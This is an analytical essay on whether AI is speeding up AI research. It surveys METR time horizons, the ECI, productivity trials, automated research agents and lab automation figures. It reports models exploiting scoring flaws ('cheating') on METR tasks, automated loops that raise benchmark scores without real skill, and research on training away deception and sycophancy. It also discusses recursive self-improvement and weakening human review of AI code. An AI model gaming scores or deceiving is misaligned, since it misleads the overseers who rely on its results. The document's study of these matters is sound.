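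The time-horizon scale may also have exaggerated the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models moved through most of this easier range during 2024, so even a steady rise in ability would have looked like an acceleration that year. This can't explain the break in the ECI, which doesn't use human time.

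Some people expected the faster pace to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, attributes it to companies rapidly increasing the compute they spend on reinforcement learning. They could do this cheaply only while reinforcement learning took up a small part of the budget, so the post predicts a return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would still have left horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings.

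That slowdown isn't visible in the ECI data up to September 2026. In November, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

### Where the measurements run out

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and it has few left that are too hard. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the other 26.

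*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. If the earlier figure is exact, the doubling time over the year was 97 days for a horizon of 12 hours, 149 days for 5 hours, and 57 days for 66 hours. The measurement is therefore compatible with either a slowdown or a dramatic acceleration relative to METR's trend since 2023. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

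Cheating adds to the uncertainty in time-horizon estimates. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so METR searches its runs for signs of this and has several people review the suspicious ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it scored the runs with cheating. The difference is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Because there are so few long tasks, rescoring a handful of runs can shift the whole curve.

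In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human times come from a small, biased sample. The tasks, for example, involve no other people or agents, rarely limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. These objections are a strong reason not to read a horizon as the length of real work that AI can take over, but they matter less for the trend. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the percentage error grew or shrank with task length, which is quite possible because METR timed people on most of the short tasks and guessed the times for most of the long ones.

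The ECI has a higher ceiling because it draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and can add new ones as models reach the top of the old ones. But it also gets less precise near the top. The 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, and 6.4 points is equal to more than five months of progress. The interval is wider for the best models because fewer benchmarks still challenge them and because they are further from the two models whose scores fix the scale.

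### Half the time or four times in five

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, both horizons come from the same fitted curve. If h is the 50% horizon and t is how long a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^k is ¼, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/k). With k at 1, a model that has an 80% horizon of one hour has a 50% horizon of four hours. With k at 0.5, the same 80% horizon goes with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

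A flatter curve can therefore lengthen the 50% horizon a great deal with no gain in the tasks the model does reliably. Something like this may have happened in early 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 14 hours, slightly above the trend, and an 80% horizon of one hour, on the trend or just below it. I trust the 80% horizon more, since METR has far more tasks of around an hour than of around 14 hours.

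(An 80% horizon doesn't quite mean that the model succeeds four times in five at any given task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its 50% horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.)

### Why the two measures can disagree

The ECI and the time horizon cover different skills. METR's tasks are mostly multi-step software work, while maths probably has more influence on the ECI's upper end. If a company improves its models mainly at coding, time horizons can start growing faster while the ECI continues on its existing trend. The two measures also include different models. METR tests a small selection, and by August 2026 it had not published time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

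The size and timing of the 2024 acceleration in AI progress depend on the measure. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in April on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a 40% acceleration in October on METR's time horizon measure.

In a more recent case, Todd cites outside estimates that put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on the ECI, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it appeared to show six months of progress in two. Todd considers Anthropic's version the better guide to a feedback loop and guesses that it includes more coding agents. A reader replied that both figures rest on the same Anthropic data, and that the outside estimates only convert it to Epoch AI's scale to allow comparison with other companies' models. If so, Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but close to the field's trend for the best model.

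Todd considers several explanations for the jump. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind. Anthropic might also have trained an unusually large model, which would bring later progress forward without permanently raising the pace. Models might have learned general skills for long tasks, or AI might have sped up Anthropic's research. Todd finds a fluke or a large training run most plausible, because AI was probably not speeding up research enough at the time to explain so large a jump.

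Time horizons could grow faster than exponentially even if research doesn't speed up. A model that has learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, may be able to do two-month tasks almost as soon as it can do two-week ones. One commenter on Todd's post doubts this, since a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks usually can't lead a large project for a year.

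### What a steady exponential can't show

We would expect time horizons to grow exponentially even if AI were not improving itself, because AI companies keep multiplying their compute and staff. A steady doubling time, even one as short as four months, is therefore not in itself a sign of self-improvement, though people often cite it as one.

A steady line is also consistent with AI contributing to progress. As ideas get harder to find, progress would slow unless something made up for it, and AI's help could be part of what keeps the line straight. Naam similarly argues that it takes exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the pace.

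These data would be evidence of the loop only if progress accelerated while compute and staff grew no faster than before, and no new training method explained the acceleration. The public record contains no clear case of this.

### Two readings of 2026

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that there are no signs of acceleration, and he thinks the charts overstate what AI can do. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to score them, and that real research is much messier. OpenAI has measured an 80% horizon on its own internal work, and according to Naam that horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

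*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, published on 20 November, includes tasks that require judgement. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement needs good research judgement, rising scores on coding tasks are a poor guide to how close it is.

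On the other side, Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models are the wrong ones to look at. He accepts that from these alone one can argue for a single step up at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, though he was always sceptical of that. The argument fails, he says, once one adds the models that companies keep for themselves. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic has three that are better than any public model. With unreleased models included, METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

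This is a serious gap in the public data because companies use their best internal models for AI research, often months before anyone else can test them. If companies start to hold models back for longer, the public data could show progress slowing while it speeds up inside the companies.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the best public model from any company and the other is about a single company. Scores for Anthropic's public models do appear to have risen faster on the ECI, from about 11 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 to about 23 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic began that second period about three points behind the record and ended it in the lead, so some of this was catching up. The result also depends on Claude Fable 5. If the second period ends at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier,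 the rate is about 15 points a year, close to the trend for the whole field.

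## Experiments and field studies of AI doing research and engineering

Benchmark scores don't measure how much faster people work with AI, so researchers have to compare work done with AI to similar work done without it. Most such studies concern programming, which is a large part of AI research but not all of it.

### A trial that stopped working

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces with AI couldn't inflate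 the result.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

This result is now out of date as a measure of how useful AI is. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half of them had used the main editing tool before. They thought they were working at 1.25 times their usual speed but were working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. The factor may be different for today's tools, but the error is still a reason to be careful with uplift figures that AI companies get by asking their staff.

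METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). Both intervals include no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the data as suggesting a "material acceleration", but these intervals alone don't support that conclusion.

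METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because some programmers and tasks were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. For example, if AI makes no difference to half of a programmer's ten-hour tasks and cuts the other half to two hours each, it saves 40% of the total time. But if the programmer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial shows no speed-up.

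Timing the work also became difficult, because programmers who give a task to an agent and do something else while waiting can't easily say how long the task took. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, and also assigning each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Programmers then couldn't hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. As programmers rely more on AI, it becomes harder to measure in a randomised trial what they would do without it.

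### From lines of code to finished software

Companies' own records avoid this problem, since nobody has to give up AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

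The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. But some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising as the developer used it more.

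Even the 1.46 estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and his colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute part of AI's effect to general changes over time, because so many people increased their use at once in early 2026. Developers don't seem to have inflated the results by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median grew from 35 lines to 61.

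The company received 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but these data wouldn't show a fault that takes a year to cause trouble. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also finds less human review in public AI research code where there are more signs of automation, although the difference between AI-written and other pull requests disappears after weighting by contributor.

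The extra output was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on the coding tool Claude Code rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

A pull request is still a long way from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The gains below are for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone:

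| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the CES formula that Whitfill and Wu applied to compute and labour, using it once for each stage. Each stage combines the output of the stage below with the effort of checking it and putting it together. If the stage below produces A times as much and the effort stays the same, the stage's own output is multiplied by

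[θA^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ (theta) measures how much the stage depends on what comes from below. The data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, so extra code is a very poor substitute for the effort of checking it.

Suppose θ is 0.9 at every stage. Then 17.3 times as much code leads to 2.15 times as much output at the next stage, 1.74 times at the second and 1.55 times at the third. Unlimited code would give almost the same figures, because output at the next stage can rise by a factor of at most 0.1^(−1/3), or about 2.15. So a company that already writes code 17 times as fast would gain almost nothing from writing it even faster, and much more from having AI take over some of the reviewing.

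The 1.3 for releases probably understates finished work, because a project that still publishes a new version every month may now put three times as many features into it. But app store data don't suggest a large hidden gain. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of the marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any marketplace.

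An AI company has one advantage, because it can use a faster training program immediately, whether or not any customer wants it. But it has to run experiments to learn whether the idea behind the code was good, and experiments take compute. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The argument assumes that each line is worth as much as it was before 2025, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

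### Agents working towards a score

These studies measure how much AI helps people. In other experiments, researchers give agents a whole research project, and the agents do best when a computer can score the result.

Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases, as described in its *When AI builds itself*. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

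This is a large improvement in under a year, but AI is unlikely to make a real training run 52 times as fast. Code that can be sped up that much is very wasteful, but engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code behind the largest models. The human figure also comes from less than a day's work, so we don't know what speedup the same researcher would achieve in a month.

Anthropic has also had agents research how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The goal is to close the gap between the teacher's performance and what the strong model would achieve if trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. Agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer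 cleanly to full-sized models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would:

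1. read a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results;
2. propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results;
3. get another AI's approval for the code, mainly to stop cheating;
4. train a small model for about half an hour;
5. send the trained model off for scoring, post the result for the other agents, and start again.

Each method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, and these shares were combined over three to five benchmarks by a geometric mean. An agent that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so it couldn't win by concentrating on the easiest benchmark. Methods that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions didn't count.

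The agents' best methods reduced all ten behaviours and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers got $150.

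The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had one attempt each and couldn't see how it scored, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, chance would make the best score too high, by about eight points if the scores had a random error of three points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result on the unseen benchmark is better evidence that the methods work, but it doesn't show that people would have done worse with 150 attempts.

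The experiment also bears on whether many copies of one model hinder each other, though it used five agents, far fewer than a million. As Salvaggio predicted, the agents converged on the same ideas, with 98% of the methods against sycophancy using the same basic approach. But groups that explored more widely didn't do better. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods, results on a separate behavioural test improved for one behaviour and got worse for another. The agents also seem to have learned from each other. Without the shared results, the score against sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this was a single run.

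In the test closest to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. So a model can do useful work on a stronger successor. But this work improved the successor's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so it would speed up the next round of research only indirectly, if at all.

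### Small loops that already run

Several programs already improve AI software, or other programs, in a continuous loop. They all propose a change, test it, and keep it if the score goes up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list the following examples:

| System | What it changes | What scores the change |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Algorithms and other programs | An automatic test of each program |
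| Darwin Gödel Machine (2026) | The code of coding agents, which the agents rewrite themselves | Two coding benchmarks |
| Autoresearch (2026) | Code that trains a small language model | Training loss (the model's prediction error) or efficiency |
| AIDE2 (2026) | The tools and instructions of an automated experimenter | Separate benchmarks |

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to the old idea of a program that rewrites itself. It keeps a branching archive of agents, so a new agent can be built from an older one, not just from the current best. AIDE2 works one level up, improving the system that runs the experiments.

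All four meet or nearly meet the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, but none should be capable of runaway improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software around a language model but does not change the model itself. Once the tools and instructions suit the model, most remaining failures will come from the model, and better tools won't fix them. The system also leaves parts of its search procedure unchanged.

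The benchmark used to score a self-improvement loop also limits how much the loop can gain. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks is SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. According to Anthropic, models went from solving a few per cent of it to nearly all of it within two years, so a loop scored on it would soon have little room to improve. A loop may also raise its score without gaining the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. When Chen and colleagues let their agents work towards a single benchmark, the resulting methods didn't carry over to others.

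These loops are therefore growth spurts of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe. People can start another spurt with a better model or a harder test, and AI companies do so all the time. The loops would sustain themselves only if AI could also supply the better models and harder tests.

### Research without a score

A lot of research has no score to improve, so someone has to decide what would count as an answer and notice when an approach has failed. For a while, the main evidence that AI could do this was that a few AI-written papers had passed peer review. Three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

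Kirgis and colleagues explain why a paper's acceptance is weak evidence. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

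Their own experiment used better judges, who had spent months on the same questions as the agents. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model meets data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments.

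The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The experimenters fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents but gave no other technical help. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the researchers gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the researchers' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though they knew their papers weren't good enough.

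Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't specific to one model. But two research questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

The agents did not hide bad results or make up good ones. They dropped their more marketable claims when the data contradicted them, and ended up with weak negative findings.

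### Is judgement what's missing?

A likely but incomplete explanation is that the agents had the engineering skills for research and lacked a researcher's judgement. "Judgement" covers several abilities, and AI is worse at some of them than at others.

AI may already be good at predicting how an experiment will turn out. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI was, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. This ability would be very useful to a company that has more ideas than it has the compute to test. But choosing what to work on also requires judging an idea's value, since an idea that is almost certain to work may not be worth pursuing.

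Anthropic has tested models on something closer to everyday research decisions. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

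With 129 cases, each of these figures has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be fairly small. Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher's decision could have been better, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The model might have made bad suggestions at the many moments that the researchers handled well, and this test wouldn't show it. A judge from the same family of models may also prefer those models' suggestions.

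Chen and colleagues tested the value of human direction differently, by comparing 30 runs in which the agents started from an idea proposed by a human researcher with 30 in which they chose their own. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that human guidance about which method to try adds little when the agents have a good score to work towards. However, a person had still decided which behaviours to fix and how to measure them.

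In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could recognise bad research. AI reviewers criticised the drafts for many of the same faults as the human experts did, such as hand-picked examples, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But the agents treated fatal criticisms much like minor ones, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. They lacked the ability to run a project, which includes judging when a negative result is too weak to justify dropping an idea and when to abandon the whole plan.

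Training might fix this. If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, a company can use its verdicts as the reward for reinforcement learning on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Researchers could check this fairly cheaply by giving the same AI reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers.

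Relying on such a reviewer before anyone has checked it is risky. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research may produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor AI can spot, because many of its tasks are hard to define and check. The same could happen in research on AI capabilities, though people are more likely to discover a mistake there when the next model turns out worse than expected.

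How much all this slows the loop depends on how much of AI progress needs open-ended research. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind. If Anthropic is right, agents that can only improve a given score could already do a large part of the research, and people would spend more of their time deciding what to score. Choosing a good benchmark is harder than it sounds, because one that agents can improve on without making a better model is worse than having no benchmark.

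## AI companies' records of their own automation

AI companies are better placed than anyone else to say how much of their research still needs people, and some now publish figures based on real work rather than tests. But each company chooses its own measure, and outsiders can rarely check the results.

### Who writes the code

The best-known measure is the share of new code that AI writes. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 he said the share was well over 30%. Google counts code that AI suggests and an engineer accepts, so the share probably includes many lines that an autocomplete tool finished while the engineer was typing.

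By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

The 80% figure is probably too low. Anthropic can't trace every line to its author, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that other software generated. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. It is hard to believe that people wrote the remaining 20% by hand, because they would have been typing 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, when they wrote nearly all of it themselves.

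AI's share of code doesn't show how much total output has grown. If people write as much code as before and AI adds to it, output is 5 times as large when AI's share reaches 80%, and 10 times as large at 90%. If AI only replaces code that people would have written, output doesn't grow. The eightfold rise means that much of Claude's code is additional, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

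In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out work that nobody would have done without AI. An example of such work is the 800 bug fixes that Claude shipped in April, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic thinks the true figure for March was somewhat below four. If its researchers overestimated by as much as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, they produced about 2.7 times as much as they would have without AI.

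### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a measure that covers more than code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things for companies to report: how much of AI research and development AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides up its compute. The first of these is the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most:

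- At AL0, AI has no part in the work.
- At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, all without a person.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

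Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. The result depends heavily on how the rater separates AL3 from AL4. There is no sharp boundary between close direction and supervision, and more than 64% of the work is rated AL3. If slightly more generous ratings moved a quarter of that work up to AL4, the share that Claude "leads" would rise from 26% to 42% without any change in what Claude did.

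Relying on written records may also overstate AI's share of the work, because an agent leaves a log of nearly everything it does, while researchers can decide in conversation to drop a project and never write it down.

The share can also rise without any of the old work going faster. Suppose AI leads one of a company's 100 monthly tasks, then takes on 34 new tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. It now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, while the other 99 take as long as ever. New tasks can't explain all of Anthropic's increase, but the 800 bug fixes show that some of Claude's work is of this kind.

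### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, it claims to have reached this goal. By "research intern", OpenAI means a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

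The intern still needed a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction. But these tasks were much shorter than the few days in the definition, and longer ones presumably need more help. However, agents were improving during those six months, so they may have needed less help by the end than the average suggests.

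OpenAI also reports how long its agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. A workday here is eight hours, so that is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. In an hour, an agent might write what takes a person a week, or it might wait for a program to finish.

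Agent use is very uneven. The median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. The small share is limited evidence that people do the planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than writing a training program. OpenAI says separately that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

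Some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence comes from everyday changes in how its researchers seek help. They now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for failing experiments have seen attendance fall this year, and one has stopped holding them. The teams didn't set up these sessions to measure AI, and no model had to judge the results.

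### From a share of the work to a speed

These figures measure how much work AI does, or how much work people get through with its help. They don't measure the rate of progress, which is the gain in capability over a period of time. A large increase in either amount of work can speed up progress only slightly.

Anthropic itself cites the reason, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the original working time by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

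1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work on a ten-month project instantaneous, and the other 20% is unchanged and has to come before or after it, the project still takes two months. That is five times as fast, and further improvement in AI's part of the work can't make it faster. Even if AI makes that 80% only ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 months, which is already most of the possible gain. The limit would be higher if some of the remaining work could overlap. For example, if it could be split into two one-month jobs done at the same time, the project could take one month, which is ten times as fast.

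The 80% in this example is a share of time, whereas Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines of code. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and AI made four fifths of that instantaneous, the project would go only about 1.5 times as fast. The same caution applies to the index. If the work that Claude now leads once took 26% of the time and now takes none, that alone would make the work as a whole 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also saves time on work where it only collaborates, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

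Both companies describe work piling up at the steps that AI hasn't sped up. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its own figures. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown significantly, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

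On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a new model with possibly dangerous hacking abilities, to more secure systems. Over the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other uses for it ready, which suggests that a shortage of compute limits OpenAI more than a shortage of experiments does. If so, agents that write and propose experiments faster will mostly add to the experiments waiting for compute, unless they also help researchers choose better experiments or run them with less compute.

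### Evidence that pointed the other way

Two pieces of evidence from September 2026 suggested that progress had sped up less than the growth in automation might imply. One came from Anthropic, whose safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In Claude Opus 5.5's system card (the document that reports a new model's safety tests), Anthropic found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Zvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the card.

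"At least 1.5-fold" doesn't rule out a doubling, and the test for a doubling is demanding. Progress has to become twice as fast because of AI, and stay that fast. If a company's progress doubles in speed, but faster growth in compute would have made it 1.4 times as fast anyway, AI contributed a factor of only about 1.43. Showing that a faster pace has lasted also takes several new models. The test will therefore tend to come out negative for months after a real doubling has begun.

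The estimates did rise. According to Zvi, a later system card, for a Claude Haiku model, gave a figure of about 1.7-fold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in an early amendment to the prospectus for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model fell short of the threshold. Zinner argues that both can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the November statement is about where the company's research is going. That is fair, but it means that the November determination is partly a forecast, and that the September finding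 meant little more than that the threshold had not yet been shown to be met.

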